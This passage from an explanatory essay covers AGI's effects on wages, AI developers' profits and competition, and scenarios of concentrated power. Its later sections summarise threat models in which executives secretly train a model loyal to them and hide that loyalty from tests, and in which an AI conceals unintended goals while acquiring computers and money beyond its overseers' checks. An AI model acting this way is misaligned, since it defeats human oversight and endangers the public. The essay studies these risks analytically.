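Here Q is the amount of computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker adds as much output as c units of computing power, so the wage is A × c.

Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers and 10,000 chips. Each chip produces $3,000 of goods a year, and it takes ten chips to replace a worker. Each worker then earns $30,000, and workers receive half of the total income of $60 million. If the number of chips rises to a million, total income rises to about $3 billion. Each worker still earns $30,000, but workers as a group receive only 1% of total income. As the number of chips keeps growing, their share tends to zero and output grows at the same rate as computing power.

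People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

In the model, tying wages to the cost of computing is less alarming than it may sound. That cost has fallen for decades, but the value of a chip's work stops falling because there is always more useful work for an additional chip to do. Patel observed a hint of this in June, when Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since.

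Restrepo also considers an economy in which AGI does scientific research. Output then grows faster than computing power, because some of that power goes into improving technology, which makes the rest more productive. The equations imply that wages rise too, but more slowly than output, so labour's share of income still tends to zero.

### Would workers be worse off?

Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so in an efficient economy they would already have moved there.

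The proof requires labour and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to compete with data centres for them, and their wages could fall. Restrepo thinks AGI would also help expand the supply of such inputs, but if it did not, wages would have no similar guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't cover individuals. A specialist might earn $200,000 because AI can't yet do one essential task. In the example above, that wage would drop to $30,000 on the day AI could do it. Restrepo expects a smoother transition if computing power is the main constraint, since firms would then automate each task gradually. If the main constraint is the need for better algorithms, new abilities and the resulting wage losses would arrive suddenly. Imas cites the precedent of American telephone operators, whose work companies automated between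 1920 and 1940. The operators found other jobs, but at lower pay.

It is also unclear how soon labour's share would fall. Restrepo quotes estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. At those rates, 8 billion brains can do at least 80,000 times as much computing as all the computers. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, labour could keep a large share for years after the first AGI. But better software might greatly reduce the computing needed.

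### Would people pay for human work anyway?

Labour could also keep a high share of income if people want other people to do certain things. Imas calls this work the relational sector, which would include live performers and doctors who explain diagnoses made by AI. As machine-made goods become more plentiful, people might spend a larger share of their money on this work.

On Patel's podcast, Imas described an experiment with an art print. When there was only one copy, people would pay much more for it if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI version. Imas thinks people were paying for a connection with the artist. One experiment with prints can't establish how much people would pay for a human accountant, and Imas does not claim to know whether labour's share will rise or fall.

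Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows that even a mild preference for human work could be enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But in a competitive market the price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction that a little more of it would bring, and this falls very quickly for machine-made goods as they become plentiful. If L stays at 1, labour receives about 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

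Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall in the long run. People's satisfaction with a fixed list of goods may level off, but machines also produce new kinds of goods. A Mongolian economist long ago might have predicted that, once everyone had enough horses and yogurt, people would spend all their extra money on singers. Instead they bought cars and computers. Human services also take customers' time, so people may skip a human performance, even a free one, if machines offer something far more enjoyable.

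Other things could become valuable because they stay scarce, such as land, or because rivals keep trying to outspend one another, as in war and advertising. Some people never seem to have enough capital, so they save more than everyone else. In time they may own most of the wealth and spend it mainly on machines.

Trammell has the stronger argument, though neither side has much data. Labour's share of income has been high mainly because production needed people, and AGI would remove that need. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of American GDP, and their wages for less than 0.6%. The relational sector includes more than these industries, but it would still have to grow enormously to replace the wages people now earn from other work.

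Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Trammell, in an essay for Forethought, compares human workers with Italians, who earn only a small part of the world's income but more than they would if they were the only people in it. Trammell also thinks wages could fall to zero, for instance if human services were no longer worth the customer's time.

### Which owners would gain?

Besides AI companies, capital includes chips, data centres, power stations, land and shares in the firms that use AI. In Restrepo's model, capital ends up with nearly all the income even though the model assumes competitive markets, in which no AI developer earns monopoly profits.

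If competition left AI developers with as little profit as airlines make, much of what their customers paid would still go to the owners of the chips and data centres. AGI could therefore enrich capital owners as a group whether or not a particular developer avoided low profits.

Owners who reinvest their income would grow richer than those who spend it, because in the example with a million chips each chip still earns only $3,000 a year, and owners have become richer by acquiring more of them. People who own nothing but their labour would fall far behind both groups. According to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Trammell and Patel have argued that almost nothing except a worldwide progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Restrepo mentions two other possibilities, a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource whose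 returns everyone shares.

Governments could also give people shares in companies, but they would have to choose which ones. Patel raised the possibility of Anthropic becoming worthless while some unknown robotics company took over. In that case, people would do well if they owned a little of every company but would lose their whole stake if they owned only Anthropic.

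## Would the company that builds AGI keep the profits?

Even if the owners of capital receive most of the income after AGI, the company that builds AGI may get very little of it. Many investors expect that company to earn a great deal, because it could collect much of what businesses now pay office workers. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) puts those wages at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. Graylin, a technology executive who researches the economics of AI at Stanford, argues that the first company to reach AGI will not capture that money.

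### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the boldest public version of the investors' view. The rocket company, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, filed it on 1 June, before selling shares to the public. In the filing, SpaceX estimates its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion. As Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) explains, that is the most revenue SpaceX could have if it won every possible customer, and only slightly less than the output of the American economy.

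AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of SpaceX's total market estimate, including $22.7 trillion, or 80% of the total, for "enterprise applications". Rockets and satellite internet make up about 7%. SpaceX leaves out China and Russia, and it warns investors not to rely too heavily on its market estimates. In 2025 its AI division, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. The division's revenue would have to grow more than 8,000-fold to match the estimated AI market.

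Graylin infers that most of the $22.7 trillion is wages, since the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and other information technology. This seems reasonable, because SpaceX is developing Macrohard, a system meant to imitate the computer work of entire companies.

### Market size and value created

Suppose a lawyer reviews a contract for $400, and an AI could do it equally well with $10 of computing power. Switching to the AI creates $390 of value, assuming the lawyer finds other work worth as much. If only one developer has such an AI, it can charge almost $400 and keep nearly all of that value. If rivals push the price down to $12, the developer keeps $2 and the customer saves $388.

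The AI creates the same value in both cases, but the market is worth $400 per contract in one and $12 in the other. Lower prices would bring in more customers, though probably not 33 times as many. Estimating the AI market from today's wages therefore means assuming that prices will stay near those wages while costs fall sharply, which can only happen if competition is weak.

Competition has usually limited how much innovators keep. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (William Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

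Here are two illustrative calculations:

- If AGI created $22.7 trillion of value a year and innovators kept 2.2% of it, they would earn about $0.5 trillion a year.
- If one company had a monopoly on AGI for six months and reached 5% of a market worth $22.7 trillion a year, its revenue would be about $0.57 trillion.

The two answers are close by coincidence. The $0.5 trillion is annual profit for all the innovators together, calculated by treating SpaceX's market estimate as if it were value created. The $0.57 trillion is one company's revenue, before any costs, and it stops when the monopoly ends. Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over the whole economy, so a company with an unusually strong position could keep much more.

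The monopoly calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions:

| Length of monopoly | Share of the market reached | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | $0.06 trillion |
| 6 months | 5% | $0.57 trillion |
| 1 year | 10% | $2.3 trillion |
| 2 years | 20% | $9.1 trillion |

A short monopoly is worth little if businesses take years to adopt AGI. The top row's figure, about $57 billion, is less than Anthropic earns in a year at its current rate.

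### The argument that competition will remove the profit

The case against the windfall doesn't depend on AGI being disappointing. It goes like this:

1. The leading developers use similar chips and similar data.
2. Once AI can improve its own software, each developer's software will end up performing about equally well.
3. Their products will then be close substitutes.
4. Competition between close substitutes pushes the price down to the cost of production.
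5. So developers will earn almost no profit from AGI, however valuable it is.

SpaceX seems to accept much of this. It expects an AI company's long-term finances, at any given level of intelligence, to depend on how cheaply it can supply computing. It divides that cost into the model, the hardware and the energy, and expects an advantage in the last two. It doesn't list the model as a cost advantage, although it thinks X's stream of posts makes its model better. So SpaceX expects to profit largely from owning cheap computers, and it also plans to sell some of its computing power to other companies.

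### Do rivals have the same chips and data?

Developers have very unequal access to chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

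Data are more equal, because everyone can train on roughly the same public text. But a developer with many customers can see which answers they accept and which they correct, and SpaceX has about 350 million posts a day from X. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding, where there is plenty of public code and computers can check the results. Private data probably matter more in fields without those advantages, such as sales or management. Even then, if a company sold its data to every developer, that company would profit from the data and the developers would still have similar products.

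### How quickly do rivals catch up?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good test of whether software converges. If an open-weight model is as good as a developer's best model, any company with suitable chips can compete with that developer.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a recurring pattern in which a leading developer makes an advance and sells it, and rivals then work out how it was done. Some also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Open models took until July 2024 to overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in early 2023. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. More recently, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in six months.

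Zhipu did this on less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget, so a large budget evidently doesn't protect a method for long. But Zhipu was catching up with an existing model, while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new ones every 51 days on average. Both companies therefore had newer models by the time open models matched their earlier ones.

Other researchers measure how far open models lag behind the best closed model at a given time. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists other estimates. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives an estimate from the UK government's AI safety institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests and private tests, whose questions developers can't see.

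| Who estimated it | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capabilities | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months |
| UK institute, August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
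| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open models do well on public tests partly because their developers trained them on similar tasks. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. So software does seem to converge, but with a delay of perhaps four to ten months. Evidence is mixed on whether the delay is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models caught up in about half the time with each new generation. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

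Whether a developer can profit from a lead of a few months depends on what customers want. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models never finish catching up. This is convincing for work where being better than a rival matters, such as defending a computer network against attackers who also have AI. It is less convincing for bookkeeping, because once a cheap model keeps the books correctly, nobody needs to pay for a more capable one.

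### When is a cheaper model good enough?

Many customers already think cheaper models are good enough. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong says that use of open-weight models surged in one quarter because the leading models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer adds that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that use of Chinese models tripled while use of American ones rose by two thirds.

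Growth in the use of cheap models can exaggerate how much revenue is moving to them. If cheap models processed 90% of all tokens at a fiftieth of the price of other models, they would account for only about 15% of revenue.

Whether a cheap model saves money depends on how much its failures cost to fix. Suppose an expensive model completes 85% of programming tasks at $1 an attempt, and a cheap one completes 65% at 10 cents. If a programmer spends $20 worth of time fixing each failure, the average task costs $4.00 with the expensive model and $7.10 with the cheap one. The cheap model saves money only if a failure costs less than $4.50 to fix. A developer can therefore charge far more for a more reliable model, at least while people still have to fix the cheaper one's failures.

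### Falling prices and rising margins

The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 13. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of a token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Du's rate is probably lower because it doesn't adjust for how much better the models have become.

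Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a given job fell only fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They conclude that at least today's AI abilities are likely to become a commodity, with interchangeable suppliers. They add that this could happen more slowly, for example if much of the useful work turned out to need larger models.

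*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the most advanced models has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year. A developer can therefore sell last year's abilities for almost nothing and still earn more from this year's.

Falling prices also don't reduce margins if costs fall just as fast. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026) that OpenAI once lost money on every answer from GPT-4. He said a megawatt of computing now costs a developer $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has brought in as much as $50 million in revenue from one. At that rate, 70 to 80 cents of each dollar of revenue would be left to pay for research, training and staff.

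Most of that money doesn't become profit. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by August, and its spending on computing was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, or about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. Some of that computing serves customers, and some goes into developing the next model. If rivals will catch up within months, a developer has to keep paying for new models just to protect its margin on the current one. Research costs can then use up the profit, even if each answer sells for far more than it costs to produce.

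Dylan Patel said in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly lost money until 2026. Anthropic became profitable in the second quarter, and he thought OpenAI might in the third.

### Could two companies buy most of the chips?

Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to have most of the world's computing power by 2028. About a third of the new capacity in 2026 is for them, though other companies often build it and rent it to them. He thinks they can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. If a developer can earn $50 million from a megawatt and another buyer can earn only $20 million, the developer can offer $25 million and still have $25 million left.

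The two companies could hold more than half of all AI computing power by the end of 2028 if their share of new capacity keeps rising. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, one year's chips account for 60% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of that year. If the two companies took half of the new capacity in 2027 and two thirds in 2028, they would have about 55% of the total by the end of 2028, even if they had no chips from before 2026. But their share of new capacity would have to double in two years, while, by Dylan Patel's estimates, the world's yearly spending on that capacity grew from a little over $1 trillion to more than $2 trillion.

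Having most of the chips would not guarantee large profits. Two companies with similar products can still start a price war if both have spare capacity. When computing is scarce, they have little reason to cut prices, because neither could serve the extra customers, but they also bid against each other for chips. If a megawatt of computing cost $45 million, a developer earning $50 million from it would keep only a tenth of its revenue, and most of the gain would go to whoever supplied the computing.

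Customers' reluctance to switch could protect margins too. A bank that has tested an AI agent on thousands of internal procedures would have to repeat the tests before switching to another. Graylin doubts that customers are loyal, and points out that many subscribers left OpenAI for Anthropic in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Individual subscribers can leave much more easily than banks. But AGI might make switching easier for banks as well, since it could do most of the testing and reprogramming.

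### How AGI arrives

If AGI comes from scaling up widely known methods, several developers will probably reach it within months of one another. The only barrier would be the cost of chips and power. Profits would depend on how many developers could afford to compete, and much of the money would go to chip and power suppliers.

If AGI requires a secret method, its inventor could have a monopoly until rivals copied it. So far, rivals have usually needed less than a year to copy such methods. Selling access to the model makes copying easier, because rivals can study its answers and train on them. The inventor might do better to keep the model private and compete with its would-be customers. In the contract example, it could open a law firm and keep most of the $390 per contract. But the new firm might still be waiting for licences and clients when the monopoly ended.

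If AI improves itself very quickly, a small lead could grow. For example, two developers might have the same number of chips, but one starts automated research six months before the other. In the model of self-improvement described earlier, progress depends on a number r, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the leader's software is twice as efficient as its rival's when the rival starts. With r = 2, it is nearly five times as efficient as the rival's after the leader's fourth doubling. With r = 0.5, it is only a third more efficient than the rival's after the leader's second doubling.

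Once r fell below 1, the rival would start to catch up, unless the leader had used its advantage to buy up the chips or gain political power. Fast self-improvement could therefore produce the largest lead of the three routes, and later leave the two companies closest together. The premise that AI will make everyone's software equally good may hold in the long run but not in the first two years, when a monopolist would earn most of its profits.

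### Who gains if the developer does not?

In a competitive market, most of the gain goes to whoever owns something scarce that the others can't do without. In the contract example, the $390 of savings could go to any of several groups:

| What is scarce | Who gets most of the $390 |
|---|---|
| The AGI itself | The developer |
| Chips | Chipmakers and owners of existing chips |
| Sites with enough electricity | Landowners and energy companies |
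| None of these | Customers |

Chipmakers seem to be doing best so far. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* reports that every type of company supplying AI developers, including chipmakers such as Nvidia, had record revenue in 2026 even though AI prices fell. Wing VC is an investment firm, so it may benefit if these companies do well. Chipmakers would lose some of their advantage if customers made their own chips, as SpaceX hopes to do with Tesla and Intel, or if chip production caught up with demand.

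Landowners would gain only in some places. Cheap land is plentiful, and a data centre can serve customers far away, but much less land has a large power supply. SpaceX wants to avoid this shortage by putting data centres in orbit from 2028. If that proved cheap, it would limit how much anyone could charge for a site on Earth.

Customers gain when chips, power and good models are all plentiful. Graylin and two colleagues studied 51 companies' AI projects and concluded that success depended on the organisation rather than its choice of model. The median productivity gain was 71% when AI agents worked alone and passed only difficult cases to people, compared with 30% when people had to approve the AI's work. The model developers received fees but not these gains.

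The companies that use AI may not keep the gains for long either. If one law firm can use AI to review a contract for $12, it can charge $390 and still undercut its rivals. Once its rivals have the same AI, they will have to lower their fees too, and the savings will go to clients. A law firm could keep part of the savings only if it had something AI didn't give its rivals, such as a reputation or a licence few others could get.

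## Could one company come to control the economy or the government?

Competition may leave the developer of AGI with little profit, but a developer with a large enough lead might escape competition. It could then dominate production and perhaps political decisions. A few people, or the AI itself, might also gain control without any company dominating its market first. These scenarios are speculative, since nobody has built AI that could bring them about, but one can still work out what each requires.

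### Entering one industry after another

The anonymous blogger catboosted, in *The Last Company*, predicts that leading developers will stop selling their best models and compete with their customers instead. The steps are:

1. A developer builds a model several times as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and tells nobody.
2. It picks an industry that spends a lot on intellectual work and is cheap to enter.
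3. It sets up a firm there in which AI does all of that work, and takes customers from the older firms.
4. It uses the profits to enter the next industry.
5. If the government brings a competition case, AI lawyers delay it until the developer has a large share of the economy.

Catboosted imagines Anthropic running hospitals, laboratories and a bank, but there is little evidence for this. Anthropic bought a biotechnology company for $400 million, and it has worked with a start-up that let Claude run a vending machine and later a shop in San Francisco. Neither the vending machine nor the shop was much of a commercial success. Catboosted blames the model's limited intelligence and expects a better model to make a profit, but this is a guess.

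The plan also works only if the secret model is much better than the best model anyone can buy. Suppose an ordinary insurer spends $100 to handle a claim, while the developer's insurer spends $40. The developer can charge $99 and keep $59. If ordinary insurers can then buy a rival's model that cuts their cost to $45, the developer can keep at most $5.

Rivals have usually caught up in less than a year, so the developer might enter only a few industries before its advantage disappeared. If it kept the model secret, it would also lose the revenue from selling access, which it needs to pay for chips. Catboosted thinks the secret would most likely get out through researchers who left for better-paid jobs at rivals.

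Governments might help a company gain this control. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which governments want growth and fear foreign competitors, so they give AI companies looser rules than other firms. The AI companies use this advantage to absorb industries such as energy and logistics, and security concerns then draw them into partnership with the state. By that point, they could harm a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, and it would happen only if rivals couldn't cheaply catch up with the leading models.

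### Outgrowing everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious route to such an advantage is military, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines an economic one, in which the leader grows until everyone else is insignificant.

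Today, a large economy and a small one can grow at the same percentage rate for decades, and their relative sizes stay the same. After AGI, an economy could turn its output into more workers by building chips and robots, so growth might speed up as the economy got larger. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size, which gives

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc of countries starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, so the first is 1.5 times as large as the second. When the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown 2.5-fold, so the first is 6 times as large as the second. When the first has grown 100-fold, it is 51 times as large as the second.

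The equation leaves out trade between the two blocs. If the other countries trade freely among themselves, they grow as a single economy, so the leading country needs more than half of world output to grow faster than they do. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the US share could pass half after AGI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

Copying is a bigger problem for the leader, because countries that are behind can adopt technology without inventing it, as Japan and China did. To prevent this, the leader would have to turn down many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

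A company might be better coordinated than a country, but it would start far smaller. In Forethought's scenario, a developer automates AI research first, then buys most of the chips and so becomes the only supplier of leading AI. Before that monopoly ends, it has to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company had $1 trillion and nine months left, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion.

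Forethought had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. A later note says faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first. Even so, the essay concludes overall that one company outgrowing the world is plausible but unlikely.

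In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two rival economies, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The leader's better AI could spread faster through its economy, producing more data to improve the AI and more income to buy hardware. With a six-month head start, the leader's income was at least 100 times its rival's after 20 years in 45% to 53% of the runs. With a 24-month head start, the share was 58% to 62%. But whatever the head start, conditions favoured convergence in a fifth to a quarter of the runs.

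Those percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. In 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap, a lead in technology tended to widen by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. Most of the other 4% came from leaders that reinvested their income in hardware. The chosen ranges built the tendency to widen into about 62% of all runs. The model also describes whole economies and leaves out alliances and wars. It is more useful for showing that a lead can grow or shrink for economic reasons than for estimating how likely either is.

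### How much is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose two developers have the same number of chips, and a rival always needs six months to get hold of the leader's latest methods. Software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate by Genewein and colleagues. The leader's advantage then depends on how fast AI is improving:

| Pace of progress | Normal progress made in six months | Leader's software compared with its rival's |
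|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 1.7 times as efficient |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 3 times as efficient |
| Ten times as fast | 5 years | 243 times as efficient |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the delay might stay at six months because leaks and spying happen at ordinary human speed, even if the research they reveal happens much faster.

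But the rival may speed up too. If the rival is six months of normal work behind when both developers become ten times as fast, it can do that work in about 18 days, and the leader's software stays only 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. Faster progress gives the leader a bigger advantage only if the rival speeds up later or keeps waiting for the leader's methods.

METR's best guess is that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, which would put a company like Anthropic in the middle row. Being three times as efficient as a rival is a valuable advantage, but the rival could match it by having three times as many chips.

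Even in the bottom row, software alone would not give the leader factories. Sytsma uses construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Superintelligence might shorten these times, but a six-month lead would probably end before most of the projects were finished. A company with a short lead would benefit more from using it for activities that need only computers, such as research, finance, persuasion and hacking.

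### Taking power without people's cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could help a small group seize power. Anyone who tries this today needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse or warn others. If AI could do their work, the group would need far fewer of them.

The process might go like this:

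1. AI takes over much of the work of a government, an army or a powerful company.
2. A few people gain control over whose orders the AI follows.
3. Employees who would have objected no longer do the work, so they have nothing to refuse.
4. The group uses the AI to remove the remaining limits on its power.

The group might gain control in several ways. A head of state could order AI that obeyed them rather than the law. A developer's executives could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and other organisations might then adopt it without knowing. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning or cyberattacks.

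Company executives trying to seize power would start with much less than a head of state, who already has legal authority and an army. They would probably need the state to depend heavily on their AI first. If the AI were secretly loyal to them, that loyalty would also have to go undetected in every test by the company's staff and customers. And as long as people do most of the policing and fighting, they can refuse to help. But a group might need only a short lead in AI to seize power, because it could then use that power to stop others from catching up.

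One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who used AI to seize power might soon lose it. They would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily have other people oversee it, so an AI with its own aims could take power from them much more easily.

### When the AI takes control

An AI system might also take control from the company that built it without help from plotters. Christiano thinks a rapid intelligence explosion would probably cause developers to lose control of their AI at some point. Mowshowitz quotes Christiano's estimate that the risk over the next year is more like 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

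In this scenario, AI does more and more of a company's research, until the staff can no longer check it properly. If the AI has learned goals the company didn't intend, it can hide them while gaining access to more computers and money. Christiano doubts that the companies' risk assessment methods would detect this in time. He also thinks their security is so weak that someone might well steal a dangerous model if a company delayed it. Weak security would also make it hard for a company to keep a long lead.

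Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any plan by the AI to take power. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on people's work.
2. Firms and governments that replace people with AI will outcompete those that don't.
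3. As they need people less, people lose influence over them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. In the end, people could be unable to command resources or change what happens, although nobody intended this.

Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and their money comes mainly from wages. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities.

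A company could go through the same process on a smaller scale. At first, its managers might review every purchase that an AI recommended. If a competitor bought faster by skipping these reviews, they might skip them too. Years later, the board could be signing plans that no director understood. The shareholders would still own the company, but they would not know enough to direct it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is fair, because people would keep much of their bargaining power if AI stopped improving while important work still required them. It also matters whether people can reverse each step. Kulveit and colleagues think that anyone who resists alone will lose to competitors who don't. That is convincing for a single firm but less so for a government, which can impose the same rule on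 every firm in its territory. But governments also compete with one another, so they may hesitate to do this.

### What would have to be true?

The scenarios have quite different requirements:

| Scenario | AI needed | Lead over rivals | Robots | Secrecy | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer enters industry after industry | AGI that is much better than any model on sale | Several years | Only for physical industries | About methods, to prevent copying | Allows it or acts too slowly |
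| A developer outgrows its rivals | Probably superintelligence | Months if growth is extremely fast, otherwise years | Yes, in enormous numbers | About methods | Does not intervene |
| A few leaders seize power | AGI reliable enough to replace officials and soldiers | Months for a company, possibly none for a head of state | Perhaps not at first, but probably to hold power by force | Essential for hidden loyalties | Fails to stop it, or its own leaders do it |
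| AI suddenly takes control | Superintelligence or close to it | None | Eventually, to do without people | The AI hides its aims | Notices too late |
| People gradually lose control | AGI in wide use | None | More as the process continues | None | Fails to act, or encourages it |

If human-level AI is impossible, all five fail. If AGI is distant, they are all postponed, which gives governments time to write laws and researchers time to learn how to control AI. Gradual progress and a close race have less uniform effects:

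| Scenario | If progress is gradual | If several companies reach AGI together |
|---|---|---|
| A developer enters industry after industry | Mostly fails, because others can copy each advance | Fails unless the companies cooperate |
| A developer outgrows its rivals | Fails unless it can protect its lead for many years | Fails for a company, though a country could still outgrow others |
| A few leaders seize power | Becomes harder, because people have time to add safeguards | Becomes harder for executives, but not necessarily for a head of state |
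| AI suddenly takes control | Becomes less likely, because there may be warnings | Remains possible, and racing leaves less time for safety |
| People gradually lose control | Remains possible | Remains possible, and competition makes it faster |

Domination by one company therefore has the most demanding requirements: a large lead, enough time to use it, and a state that lets the company continue. This seems unlikely at present because no leading developer is far ahead of the others. Humans could lose control to AI even if no company is ahead, so evidence of strong competition is not a reason to worry less about that risk.

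### How the Pentagon treated Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gives some idea of whether a state would intervene as an AI company gained power. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

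Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

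Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged both uses in court. The courts reached opposite conclusions, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a technology industry association. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

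The judges in Washington disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The law refers to sabotage and manipulation, and Anthropic argued that these terms meant hostile acts. The majority held that the law did not require hostile intent, so a supplier could be a risk because of limits it enforced openly. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority also accepted that the restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

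In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

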